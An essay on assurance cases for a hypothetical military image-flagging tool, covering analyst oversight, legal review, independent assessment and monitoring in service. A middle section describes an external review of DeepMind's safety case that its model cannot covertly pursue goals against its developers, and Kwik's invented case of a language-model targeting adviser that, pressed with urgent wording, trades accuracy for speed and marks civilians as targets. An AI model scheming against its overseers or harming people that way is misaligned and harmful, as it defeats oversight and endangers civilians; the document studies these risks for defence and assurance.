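By the end of testing, the defence ministry has a design file, training records and test results showing that 30 analysts caught 258 of 300 wrong flags. The approving commander still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the image-flagging tool. An assurance case sets out the reasons for approval in a form that other people can challenge. Safety engineers have long used the method for dangerous and complex systems. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces its formal adoption in the UK offshore industry to the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion.

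### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that evidence can support or undermine, such as "analysts catch at least 80 per cent of wrong flags in daylight, at up to 60 flags an hour". The evidence for this claim is the result of the seeded-error test. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument is that the analysts and images in the test resemble those in service. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not prove, such as that the queue never releases more than 60 flags an hour to one analyst.

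Assurance specialists call a reason to doubt any part of an assurance case a "defeater". Some defeaters contradict the claim, as when a month of logs shows that analysts caught only 60 per cent of wrong flags. Others give reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the contractor chose the analysts for the test, their 258 correct rejections still happened, but they reveal little about the rest of the unit. The ministry must change the system or how it is used in the first situation, and needs a better test in the second.

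Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, as a "goal". Below it, a "strategy" explains how smaller goals support it, and each branch ends in a reference to evidence. Porter and colleagues stress that a finished case gives defeasible reasons, which new information can overturn. It is therefore weaker than a mathematical proof, and the people who write it should state what would change their minds.

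The top-level claim needs the most careful wording. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, the authority structure and the criteria for acceptable risk. The authority structure is easy to forget because it concerns people and does not appear in a software specification.

### A compact case for the image-flagging tool

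The ministry's top-level claim might read: "Version 3 of the tool and the trained analysts of the border intelligence unit are together acceptable for adding vehicles to the intelligence picture, using images taken between sunrise and sunset over desert and open farmland, at no more than 60 flags per analyst per hour. Any analyst may pause the tool. No one may select a target based on a flag alone." "Acceptable" means that the analysts and tool meet the pass marks set before the test, and that the commander has accepted in writing the wrong flags that will still get through.

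The argument starts from the main hazard, which is that a civilian vehicle enters the intelligence picture as a military one. The tool can cause this only if it wrongly flags the vehicle and the analyst confirms the flag. The ministry must therefore show that she can judge a flag, knows how to, does so in practice and is allowed to reject it. It must also show that later checks can deal with the errors she misses.

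| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: the analyst has the time and information to judge each flag | Trial logs showing at least 45 seconds per flag; a record linking each interface requirement to a hazard | Nobody switches off the queue limit | Analysts rarely open the wider view |
| Training: she knows the tool's limits | Each analyst's answers on what a score of 0.7 means and which errors are most common | The course covers the installed version | Analysts have forgotten the answers three months later |
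| Testing: analysts and tool meet the pass marks | Detection share of 86 per cent among 30 analysts, with wrongful rejections and withdrawal times | The seeded errors resemble those in service | Most seeded errors were easy greenhouses |
| Authority: she may reject a flag or pause the tool without penalty | Signed orders; records of pauses in a field exercise; appraisal rules that do not reward speed | Supervisors follow the orders under pressure | Analysts report in confidence that their supervisor questions every rejection |
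| Remaining errors: later checks can handle them | A test of second officers on flags that analysts had wrongly confirmed | The commander requires this check before every strike | The second officer can see the analyst's verdict |

The last row needs its own test because the two checks may fail on the same flags. Suppose analysts miss 20 per cent of wrong flags, and second officers also miss 20 per cent when they review a set that analysts haven't screened. If the errors were independent, 40 of every 1,000 wrong flags would pass both checks. But the 200 flags analysts miss are the hardest to catch, such as lorries that look like army trucks. If second officers miss 60 per cent of those, 120 get through, three times as many. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence.

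Authority is the hardest sub-claim to support. A signed order proves that the analyst may pause the tool, but a record without any pauses could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to pause the tool. Testers can separate these explanations in a field exercise by making the tool fail visibly while a supervisor presses for quick results, and measuring how long an analyst takes to stop it.

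### Where the main methods place the human

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assurance process for US defence projects. The top-level claim in the assurance case is that the system does what it is meant to do when people use it within its set limits, and that it creates no unacceptable risk at any stage of its life. Developers first prepare for assurance by describing the system and defining its claims. They then establish assurance through repeated assessment and improvement until the relevant stakeholders accept the case, and maintain that assurance while the system is in operation.

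The framework's main advantage is that it brings separate specialists together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and neither group notices that manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. Similarly, interface designers and instructors may each approve their own work on the image-flagging tool without asking whether the analyst can apply her training at the planned workload.

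The process considers people early, when developers document foreseeable misuse, the interactions among AI, humans and other systems, and the planned accountability. However, the framework does not prescribe roles for its activities, assessment methods or an acceptable level of performance. A developer could write only "an analyst reviews every flag" under interactions. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that projects need more detail before they can apply the process.

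York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is more detailed but narrower. It covers six stages of development: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. The method suits the image-flagging tool, whose model learned from labelled images before entering service. The top-level claim in an AMLAS case is that the machine-learning component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The case explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct, which has to be proved in the safety case for the whole system.

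A short calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Let L be the largest acceptable share of flags that are both wrong and uncaught, and d the analyst's detection share. The tool's error rate e must then satisfy

e ≤ L / (1 − d)

If L is 1 per cent and planners assume that she catches 80 per cent of wrong flags, the tool is allowed an error rate of up to 5 per cent. If she actually catches only 30 per cent, the limit should be 1.4 per cent. The contractor could build a flawless AMLAS case for a tool with a 5 per cent error rate, and 3.5 per cent of all flags would still be uncaught errors because a number the contractor received from someone else was wrong.

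Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to consider human oversight and automation bias when allocating requirements to the component. But this advice is in a note, and under their conventions notes only clarify, while required steps use the word "shall". A developer can therefore follow every required step without investigating automation bias.

York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its environment, so evidence about people fits better there. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) still see a need for a separate human-centred framework. They reviewed 22 demonstration projects supported by a York programme and found that only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. In that project, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, researchers observed and interviewed people to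 learn how staff, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings affected one another. Another project called its framework "human-centred" because the framework predicted how drivers would take over from an automated car, but the project paid little attention to anything beyond the driver and the software.

One project in 22 is a striking result, but it does not measure industry practice, because the projects came from a single programme and had different aims, some of them mostly technical or legal. Preston and colleagues judged in hindsight that other projects would have benefited from a study of the work system, but they did not show that any project had overlooked a particular hazard. Their criticism gains some weight because one of them, Habli, also co-wrote AMLAS. The framework they call for does not exist yet, so the ministry would have to observe its own analysts at work and use the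 findings to check the detection share in the formula above.

Porter and colleagues instead begin by asking whether the people a system affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. In their ethical assurance argument, they examine benefits, harms and limits on human autonomy, then assess whether these are distributed fairly. The part on autonomy includes physical control, which requires that people have enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and controls they can reach. These conditions apply well to the analyst. Porter and colleagues also consider people outside the control room, whom the other methods can easily reduce to a risk figure.

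Porter and colleagues' argument sets a demanding test for military surveillance. They hold that no group should bear risk without benefit, and they provisionally assume that a system is unacceptable if its designers cannot correct this. A civilian lorry driver in the search area bears the risk of a wrong flag but cannot stop the tool or consent to its use. The ministry might reply that drivers benefit because the tool leads to fewer mistaken strikes than unaided analysis, but it would need evidence for that. Porter and colleagues illustrate their method only with an imagined robo-taxi service, which has no enemy, so the example is little help in deciding what an opposing soldier could reasonably reject. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument. A ministry that relied on their method alone could show that the analyst has a working pause button without settling who answers for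 a mistaken strike.

Some organisations document their process instead of arguing for a claim. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) guides British officials in recording their ethical deliberation, with clear roles and duties across a project. Such a record could show who chose 80 per cent as the pass mark and which objections they heard, but not that analysts reach the mark.

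| Method | What it aims to establish | Place of the human | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapusta and colleagues | The system achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk | Documented interactions, misuse and accountability | Specific roles, methods and pass marks |
| Hawkins and colleagues (AMLAS) | The machine-learning component meets its safety requirements | Advice to consider oversight when setting requirements | Proof that the requirements are right |
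| Preston and colleagues | How a work system shapes safety | People, tasks and organisation at the centre | A finished framework |
| Porter and colleagues | Affected people could not reasonably reject the system's use | Operators and others whom the system affects | Responsibility; a real application |
| The Alan Turing Institute | The team has reflected on ethics throughout the project | Named roles and recorded deliberation | Argument from measured performance |

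For the image-flagging tool, the defence framework is a suitable overall structure, and AMLAS can support the sub-claim about the software. The ministry should treat the assumed detection share as a claim that needs its own evidence. It should also use the ethical argument to identify people whose interests the technical work has missed.

### What the case contributes to legal review

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. It prescribes no procedure and gives no outside body the power to approve the result. Lawyers may disagree about whether the article covers a tool that only sorts images. The question becomes more urgent once confirmed flags contribute to strikes. A drone that attacked flagged objects would clearly be a weapon.

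A reviewing lawyer needs to know, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at military objectives. If that depends partly on an operator, the lawyer should look for test results for analysts and the tool working together, the conditions tested, the time available for each decision, and the errors that analysts usually miss. A training certificate or an organisation chart is much weaker evidence, because neither shows what people can do at the planned workload.

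The lawyer may conclude that the system is lawful only under certain conditions, such as daylight use and a maximum of 60 flags an hour. Those conditions then belong in the commander's orders and, where possible, in the software.

Approval of a design cannot settle whether each use is lawful, partly because a tool's reliability depends on where it is used. Suppose that in ordinary farmland the tool raises 1,000 flags, of which 50 are wrong. If the analyst catches 86 per cent of the wrong flags and rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones, she confirms 938 flags, of which 7, or fewer than 1 in 100, are wrong. Now suppose refugees are driving old army trucks along the road, so that 500 of the 1,000 flags are wrong. If she catches only 30 per cent of these harder cases and still rejects 2 per cent of the correct flags, she confirms 840 flags, of which 350, or 42 per cent, mark civilian vehicles.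 The tool and the analyst have not changed, but a commander who learns about the refugees can no longer rely on a confirmed flag in the same way.

A correct flag does not make an attack lawful either. If an army truck is parked beside a clinic, the commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of destroying the truck at that moment. A lawyer who approved the tool two years earlier could not have known about the clinic. Humanitarian law therefore places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, including a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

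### How an independent assessor should challenge the case

Before opening the ministry's file, an assessor should write down how the tool could cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend this order so that the developer's list does not anchor the reviewers. They also suggest that each reviewer work alone before joining a group discussion.

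Their advice comes from reviewing Google DeepMind's published safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to a whole company of about 185,000 employees.

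DeepMind argued, in part, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a bad change through without any stealth. An assessor of the image-flagging tool could similarly compare the ministry's assumptions with accidents such as the Patriot losses.

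The review has limits as an example for others to follow. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve deployment or published it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the two sides did not exchange repeated rounds of criticism and reply. The reviewers think that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

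To look for missing evidence, an assessor can trace every sub-claim to a document and ask about failed trials, earlier versions and analysts who dropped out. Each item also needs weighing. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio

probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

Suppose 99 per cent of capable units would hold complete training certificates, but so would 95 per cent of units that miss too many errors. The ratio is 1.04, so the certificates barely help distinguish the two groups. If 80 per cent of capable units would pass the seeded-error test and only 5 per cent of the others would, the ratio is 16. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues found that weighing evidence this way made them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful. They gave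 their verdicts in words, judging that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the same claim about deployment.

Talking to staff often reveals undefined roles. To find out who may restart the tool after a pause, the assessor could ask an analyst, a shift supervisor and a maintainer. If they give three different answers, the sub-claim about authority fails, even if the organisation chart is clear.

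Test users may also differ from real ones. Suppose the testers selected 30 analysts at random, but busy supervisors then swapped names, so that 20 of those tested had more than five years' experience. The experienced analysts caught 92 per cent of wrong flags and the others 74 per cent, giving the reported average of 86 per cent. Only a quarter of analysts in the whole unit have that much experience, so the unit can be expected to catch 0.25 × 92 + 0.75 × 74, or 78.5 per cent, which is below the pass mark. The assessor can discover the mismatch by comparing the test list with the duty roster.

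The assessor should be especially suspicious when the case relies on the operator to remedy every hazard. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default. *READY or Not* (2026) cautions that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. Suppose the ministry relies on the analyst to spot civilian lorries by studying the wider view (15 seconds), look for friendly vehicles in other reports (20 seconds), judge image quality (10 seconds) and remove duplicate flags (10 seconds). Each task is reasonable, but together they take 55 seconds, and the staffing plan allows 45.

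For each hazard, the assessor can ask what protection would remain if the analyst noticed nothing. If the answer is none and the hazard could lead to civilian deaths, the ministry should add a safeguard that does not depend on her attention. The software could hold back hazy images, for example, or remove duplicates before they reach the queue.

Barrett and colleagues also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against approval. In one, they argued that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing how it worked, and pointed to known weaknesses such as automation bias and alert fatigue. In a counter-case for the image-flagging tool, a critic might argue that analysts stop opening the wider view because supervisors reward speed, so the 86 per cent from the test no longer applies. The ministry would have to answer with evidence, such as logs of how often analysts open the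 view on busy days.

None of this protects anyone if the ministry can ignore the assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) notes that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure that organisations avoid them, and calls for independent auditing and oversight. For a secret military tool, the assessor may have to come from inside government, but should not report to the person running the project. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers who withhold evidence should at least state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The commander should have to answer the assessor's objections in writing before approving the tool.

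### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

Critics object that a team writing an assurance case sets out to show that its system is acceptable, and so tends to collect supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. This can have serious consequences. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the case had missed serious dangers. Those preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

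Barrett and colleagues try to counter the bias by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. This makes it harder for a comfortable assumption to go unchallenged, but reviewers who look only for faults will find some in any assurance case. The commander therefore needs to know which objections could change the decision and which concern only the drafting.

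Making a safety case takes considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 evidence artefacts in the AMLAS process. If each took two working days, the developers would spend 68 working days documenting a single component before anyone had studied the operator. This effort may be justified for a system that can kill people, but staff who have to produce 34 documents may concentrate on completing them rather than on the risks. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case does not help people understand risks if their organisation treats it as a "compliance deliverable".

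Evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents is much thinner than their wide use suggests. The offshore industry's adoption of them after Piper Alpha shows that the inquiry and regulators trusted the method, but not how many accidents it prevented, because companies that write safety cases may also change their equipment, training and management. Work on the newer AI methods does not provide this evidence either. Kapusta and colleagues outline a process, Porter and colleagues use an imagined service, and Preston and colleagues look back at completed projects. The DeepMind review better supports a narrower conclusion, that outsiders using a structured method can find important weaknesses, but it involved one team and one case, with no comparison group and no measure of harm avoided.

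To test whether a structured method improves reviews, researchers could plant known flaws in several assurance cases, such as an unrepresentative test group or a missing role. Some reviewers would use the method and others would not, and the researchers would compare the share of flaws each group found and the number of sound arguments it wrongly rejected. This is much like the seeded-error test for analysts. It would not show whether better reviews lead to fewer accidents.

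In the meantime, the ministry should not treat having an assurance case as evidence that the tool is safe. It is still useful for showing the commander which measurements and assumptions the approval depends on. Its length can vary with the stakes. If a flag only points a second camera at an object, the test report and a table like the one above may be enough. Once a flag can contribute to a strike, an outside review on the scale of the DeepMind one is a reasonable expense.

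## Keeping the assurance valid during operation

The commander approved version 3 of the tool for trained analysts working in daylight over desert and open farmland, at no more than 60 flags an hour. The evidence behind that approval applies only while these conditions hold and nobody has discovered that the tool or the analysts perform worse than the tests suggested.

### Why approval expires

Some changes are easy to see, such as when the contractor retrains the model, the ministry buys more drones, or a commander who used the flags to plan convoy routes starts using them to choose targets. Officials can then ask whether the old test results still apply.

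Other changes are gradual, as when farmers put up new greenhouses or an enemy learns which nets confuse the tool. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, review 44 studies of how engineers build responsible-AI safeguards into working systems. They warn that when the incoming data shift, a model can get worse without any obvious failure, while processor and memory use stay normal. An engineer who monitors only the servers would therefore miss the model's decline.

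The people change as well. Suppose the analysts catch 86 per cent of wrong flags, then a quarter of them leave and their replacements catch only 70 per cent. The unit's detection share falls to 82 per cent, although nobody is working less carefully. The analysts who stay also adapt to the tool, and may learn to recognise its usual mistakes or stop looking for them.

Approval can stop being valid even when nothing has changed except what people know about the system. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, calls this an "epistemic transformation" and illustrates it with two invented cases in which the system is unchanged since its approval. In one, autonomous drones kill civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, triggers a fault that extensive testing had missed. In the other, officers under pressure use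 an urgent tone when they question a targeting adviser built on a language model, which causes the model to put speed before accuracy and identify civilians as targets.

Most rules on repeating a legal review would not cover these cases, because they apply when someone modifies a weapon or its use. The US directive, for example, requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. A Belgian procedure from 2018, which Kwik quotes, comes closer to what is needed because it requires a new assessment when relevant information emerges after a review.

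The commander's approval therefore needs an end date, along with a list of changes and discoveries that would end it sooner. The AutoPractices Project advises planners to consider, before development begins, how long a system may run without review, updating or retesting.

### An operating procedure for the tool

The AutoPractices Project's toolkit contains 54 sets of practices. Those on training, use and review cover most of what the ministry has to do once the tool is in service, but the ministry must add names, numbers and deadlines. An invented version might look like this.

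| When | Action | Who acts | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each shift | Confirm that analysts have trained on the installed version and know they may reject flags and pause the tool | Shift supervisor | Analyst does not review flags that day |
| During each shift | Log flags, decisions and workload | Supervisor, using automatic records | Hold back flags above 60 an hour |
| Every month | Measure detection share, wrongful rejections and time per flag | Test officer from outside the unit | Investigate, and restrict use if errors could contribute to a strike |
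| Within a day of an error or near miss | Report it to developers, legal advisers and every unit with the same model | Whoever discovers it | Commander restricts or suspends use |
| Before an update or new purpose | Repeat the affected tests and revise the training | Developers, testers and instructors | Keep the old version or purpose |
| Every six months | Reassess the whole assurance case | Commander and independent assessor | Approval lapses |

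The supervisor's check before a shift should cover the version of the system in use. The AutoPractices Project recommends updating the training whenever a system changes and continuing to train people to question its outputs. An analyst who learned the typical errors of version 2 may look for the wrong errors in version 3.

Operators also need to practise using their authority to intervene. The toolkit's measures for intervening during use include slowing the system down, overriding it, switching it off and having several operators review a targeting decision. Once a month, the supervisor could repeat the pause test from the field exercise to check whether the analyst still acts without phoning for permission.

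Developers need to hear about the errors that analysts find, but they should be selective about which feedback they use to retrain the model. The AutoPractices Project warns that unreliable feedback can degrade a system. It also advises against applying lessons from one setting directly to another. For example, if analysts covering farmland report that most of the long, low shapes the model flags are greenhouses, developers should not suppress those flags over a desert, where the same shape may be a row of parked trucks.

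### Kwik's iterative assessment

Kwik proposes that armed forces keep reassessing a military AI system throughout its use. Legal reviewers would collect data from operations without waiting for complaints and revise their findings as soon as the data warranted it. In the drone case, they might prohibit flights in regions where people commonly wear patterned clothing. He expects such a review to take longer than the month in which his hypothetical incidents occur, so commanders must also monitor the results of each use and respond.

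Commanders can spot a pattern of mistakes only if units share their reports. Suppose each of eight platoons normally sees one mistaken identification a year. A platoon then has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing at least one in any given month, so its commander could reasonably regard a mistake as an accident. The expected total across all eight platoons is less than one a month, so if all eight report a mistake in the same month, each involving civilians in local dress, the common cause is easy to see. Kwik therefore wants reports to go to other units as well as up the chain of command. Every commander using the same algorithm should then respond, even if his own drones have never failed.

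The response should match what people have established, even if they suspect more. In the drone case, Kwik would accept a commander grounding the drones, flying them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby, or keeping them for defence in places without civilians. He would not accept a commander merely checking that nobody is wearing distinctive clothing, because the reports show that the errors affect local civilians but nobody has yet confirmed that clothing is the cause. Similarly, suppose several units report that the image-flagging tool has wrongly flagged lorries near a market. The commander should stop using flags on any lorry in the region to select targets, even if an analyst is fairly sure that the market's striped awnings are causing the errors.

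Kwik would suspend the targeting adviser immediately. If engineers then traced the fault to urgent wording, officers could in principle resume using the adviser with a list of forbidden words. He thinks it more prudent to retire the system and test it extensively, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation. He would let commanders consider how badly an operation needs the capability. This matters for the image-flagging tool, because suspending it could expose troops to vehicles that nobody has time to find by hand.

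Kwik presents his framework as best practice and acknowledges that current law may not require it. The framework also assumes that armed forces act in good faith. This assumption is important because he accepts that a commander cannot be judged unreasonable for failing to act on a risk that nobody had made foreseeable. An army could therefore protect its commanders from blame by never looking for errors. To remove this incentive, a state would have to make looking for errors a duty in itself and hold a named officer accountable for any month in which no search took place.

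### Continuous assurance in public services

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) is a civil proposal for addressing the same problem in British government departments. Chakraborty compares four frameworks that these departments encounter, from the US standards institute NIST, the OECD, the EU and the UK government. He finds that they cover checks before deployment in detail but have much less on the moment a system goes live or on how departments learn from each other's experience. His model has four parts: assessment before deployment, activation, response during operation, and learning across departments.

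One example is software that sends incoming letters to the right caseworker. In the first weeks after activation, the department records what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately and quickly the software routes them, and whether results differ between demographic groups. It sets alert thresholds, and the project team formally hands the system over to the staff who will run it. If an alert sounds later, the responsible senior official can have the model retrained, restrict its use or withdraw it temporarily. If a policy change produced many letters of a once-rare kind and the software misrouted them, the department would trace the cause, revise its purchasing requirements if necessary, and warn departments with similar software.

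Activation is useful for the image-flagging tool because the 86 per cent detection share came from a test, and the analysts may do better or worse in ordinary work. The ministry should measure the share again in the first weeks of service but keep the original pass mark as a separate minimum. If the analysts caught only 75 per cent in those weeks and the ministry adopted that as normal, later monitoring would raise no alarm about a unit that was already missing too much.

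The measurements in Chakraborty's example mainly describe the routing. They would not show how often caseworkers notice that a letter has reached the wrong desk. A department that relies on caseworkers to catch these errors should measure that too.

### What organisations have tried

Parts of these proposals are familiar practice, but hardly anyone has tested them as a whole. Chakraborty refined his model in about six discussions with officials from two departments and reports no evidence that it improves results. Kwik's cases are hypothetical. The AutoPractices Project notes that defence organisations already apply many of its practices to other military systems, but does not measure their effect on the supervision of AI.

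| Practice | Already done | Still a proposal or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing results after an attack | Last phase of NATO's targeting cycle | Routine tracking of civilian harm that can reopen a legal review |
| Monitoring changes in data | Working prototypes, experiments and some deployments | Long-term benefit in service |
| Handing over a live system and reviewing incidents | Common in British departments for IT services | An AI-specific baseline, with lessons shared across government |
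| Logging and pausing military systems | Existing practice for many systems | Evidence that these steps improve people's detection of AI errors |

Established procedures may also work poorly. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, which found that US assessments after attacks are often slow and under-resourced, and usually focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim. A ministry that adds an "assessment" step could easily end up recording which vehicles were destroyed but not who was in them.

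The technical evidence is stronger, but it concerns a narrower task. Nirujan and colleagues describe a security system that detected a shift in its data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. This shows that engineers can detect changes quickly without slowing a service down, but not that anyone makes better decisions afterwards. The review found few long-term evaluations in real use and less coverage of human oversight than of accountability or compliance. Its two screeners often disagreed at first about which full papers qualified and settled these cases by discussion, so other reviewers might have chosen a somewhat different set of studies.

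### A monthly check with seeded errors

The ministry must decide how many missed errors should trigger an investigation. Suppose the baseline detection share is 86 per cent, and each month the test officer gives the analysts 50 wrong flags among many correct ones. The expected number of catches is 50 × 0.86 = 43. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the usual variation by chance, is

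√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.86 × 0.14) ≈ 2.5

where n is the number of seeded errors and p the baseline share. A result of 38 is about two standard deviations below 43, so the ministry investigates whenever the analysts catch 38 or fewer.

An unchanged unit would still fall to 38 or below in about 4 per cent of months. Over a year, it has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If ten units run the same check, the ministry should expect about five false alarms a year. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove that the analysts have become careless.

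| True detection share | Chance of 38 or fewer catches in a month |
|---|---|
| 86% (unchanged) | 4% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 70% | 86% |

The check detects a large fall quickly but can miss a smaller one for months. If the true share drops to 80 per cent, three monthly checks have a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm, but a unit whose performance had not changed would still have a 12 per cent chance of a false alarm. The ministry could instead combine three months of results and investigate at 120 or fewer catches out of 150. That would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 3 per cent, but would detect the fall only slightly more than half the time. Monthly checks suit a tool whose flags can contribute to a strike, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than a late one, and the ministry can also track the three-month total.

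These figures assume that the baseline is right. The acceptance test was compatible with a true share between about 81 and 91 per cent. If the analysts had caught 82 per cent from the start, they would trigger an alarm in about 18 per cent of months even with no decline. Misses may also occur together, for example when everyone on a night shift is tired, which makes the results vary more than the formula predicts.

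After an alarm, the test officer should check whether the month's seeded errors were unusually hard, whether the workload was higher, and whether one group of analysts accounts for most of the misses. She can also run another 50 seeded errors within a week. An unchanged unit would fail both checks about one time in 600, while a unit that catches only 70 per cent of seeded errors would fail both about three times in four. Passing the second check does not rule out a moderate decline, which could produce one bad result and one good one.

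In the meantime, the commander can stop using new flags to select targets. Some flags that the analysts have already confirmed may also be wrong. If there are 60 flags an hour around the clock and 5 per cent are wrong, analysts who catch 86 per cent of the wrong flags miss about 300 a month, and those who catch 70 per cent miss about 650. Someone should recheck the confirmed flags that the commander still relies on, starting from the last month with a good result.

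Where a mistake could cause harm, the seeded errors belong in exercises or replayed data. Until the tool was approved, an officer could remove test flags from the results before anybody acted on them. Once it is in service, a commander may act on a confirmed flag within seconds, and one false flag left in the results could send a drone towards a civilian lorry. The test officer can instead replay recent images whose contents are now known, using the usual screen but disconnecting it from the commander's display. To keep wrong flags at 5 per cent, she needs 1,000 flags a month, which take about 17 analyst-hours at 60 an hour, or roughly 2 per cent of the time spent on live flags.

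Analysts may work more carefully when they know they are in an exercise. Comparing review times in the logs is one way to check this. If analysts spend 40 seconds on a replayed flag and 15 on a live one, the monthly result probably overstates how many errors they catch in ordinary work.

The rejection rate in live work cannot replace this check, just as approval rates could not replace seeded errors in the acceptance test. The rate falls both when analysts miss more errors and when the tool makes fewer. If 5 per cent of flags are wrong, and analysts catch 86 per cent of those and wrongly reject 2 per cent of the correct ones, they reject 62 of every 1,000 flags. If they catch only 60 per cent of the wrong flags, they reject 49. If they still catch 86 per cent but the tool's error rate halves, they reject 41.

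### When flags outnumber reviewers

Suppose new drones raise the total to 10,000 flags a day, but the ministry only has enough analysts to review 3,000. It can no longer require a person to confirm each flag. A common solution is to send analysts the cases the model is least confident about, but this can miss confident errors, such as an old army truck full of refugees that the model scores at 0.95.

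The ministry should therefore select cases by their possible consequences as well as their scores. Analysts might review all 1,000 flags in areas where the commander may order a strike, then the 1,800 lowest-scoring flags elsewhere, then a random 200 of the remaining 7,200. The other 7,000 could be used to direct a second camera, but they should not enter the intelligence picture as confirmed vehicles. An analyst must review any of these flags before anyone uses it for another purpose.

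The random sample gives an estimate of how many errors escape review. If six of the 200 flags are wrong, the best estimate is 3 per cent, or 210 wrong flags among the 7,000. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 6.4 per cent, or roughly 100 to 450 flags. Even if the sample contained no errors, there could still be about 100 wrong flags a day. Two people should check the sample independently, without seeing the tool's score, because a single analyst would miss some of the errors.

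Random sampling often misses rare errors. If one unreviewed flag in 1,000 marks a refugee convoy, a day's sample has only an 18 per cent chance of including such a flag. The test officer can add a separate sample of old military vehicles on civilian roads, where this mistake is most likely. Analysts must also continue their daily search of unflagged images.

Under selective review, the analysts see more difficult images and a larger share of wrong flags than in the acceptance test. Their old baseline, an 86 per cent detection share, may no longer apply, so the ministry cannot use it and needs to measure the share again with the new mix.

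Someone must also have the authority to set the threshold. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analysed two engineers' diaries about building a customer-support chatbot and interviews with eight AI experts. They found that people negotiated authority according to expertise, the task and their confidence in the output, often beyond their formal roles. They also note that earlier work on sending uncertain cases to people generally does not specify who may override a system, or on what evidence. The study is small and produced themes rather than a tested procedure, but it identifies the danger that, on a busy night, the person under most pressure to clear the queue may decide which cases go unchecked.

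The commander should set the tool's threshold after testers report the error rates above and below it. The shift supervisor may send more flags to analysts but not fewer, and the contractor may not change the threshold without the commander's approval. If the queue still grows too long, the supervisor should hold back flags or reduce the search area, so that the shortage of analysts remains visible to the commander.

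### What to log and who may see it

Kwik suggests that design standards could require AI systems to log every input and output, as an airliner's flight recorder does. The AutoPractices Project would scale documentation to the risk and include information from the viewpoint of the people involved. For each flag, the ministry could record the image, model version, threshold and score, when the flag appeared, how many other flags were waiting, whether the analyst opened the wider view, and what she decided. If the record omitted the queue length, an investigator might blame the analyst for confirming quickly without learning that she had nine seconds.

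The record must also show which software was running. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that calculate a digital fingerprint from the data, code and model. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a file. Before each shift, the ministry could compare the installed model's fingerprint with that of the tested model. A match would prove that the files are the same, but not that the model still suits the terrain.

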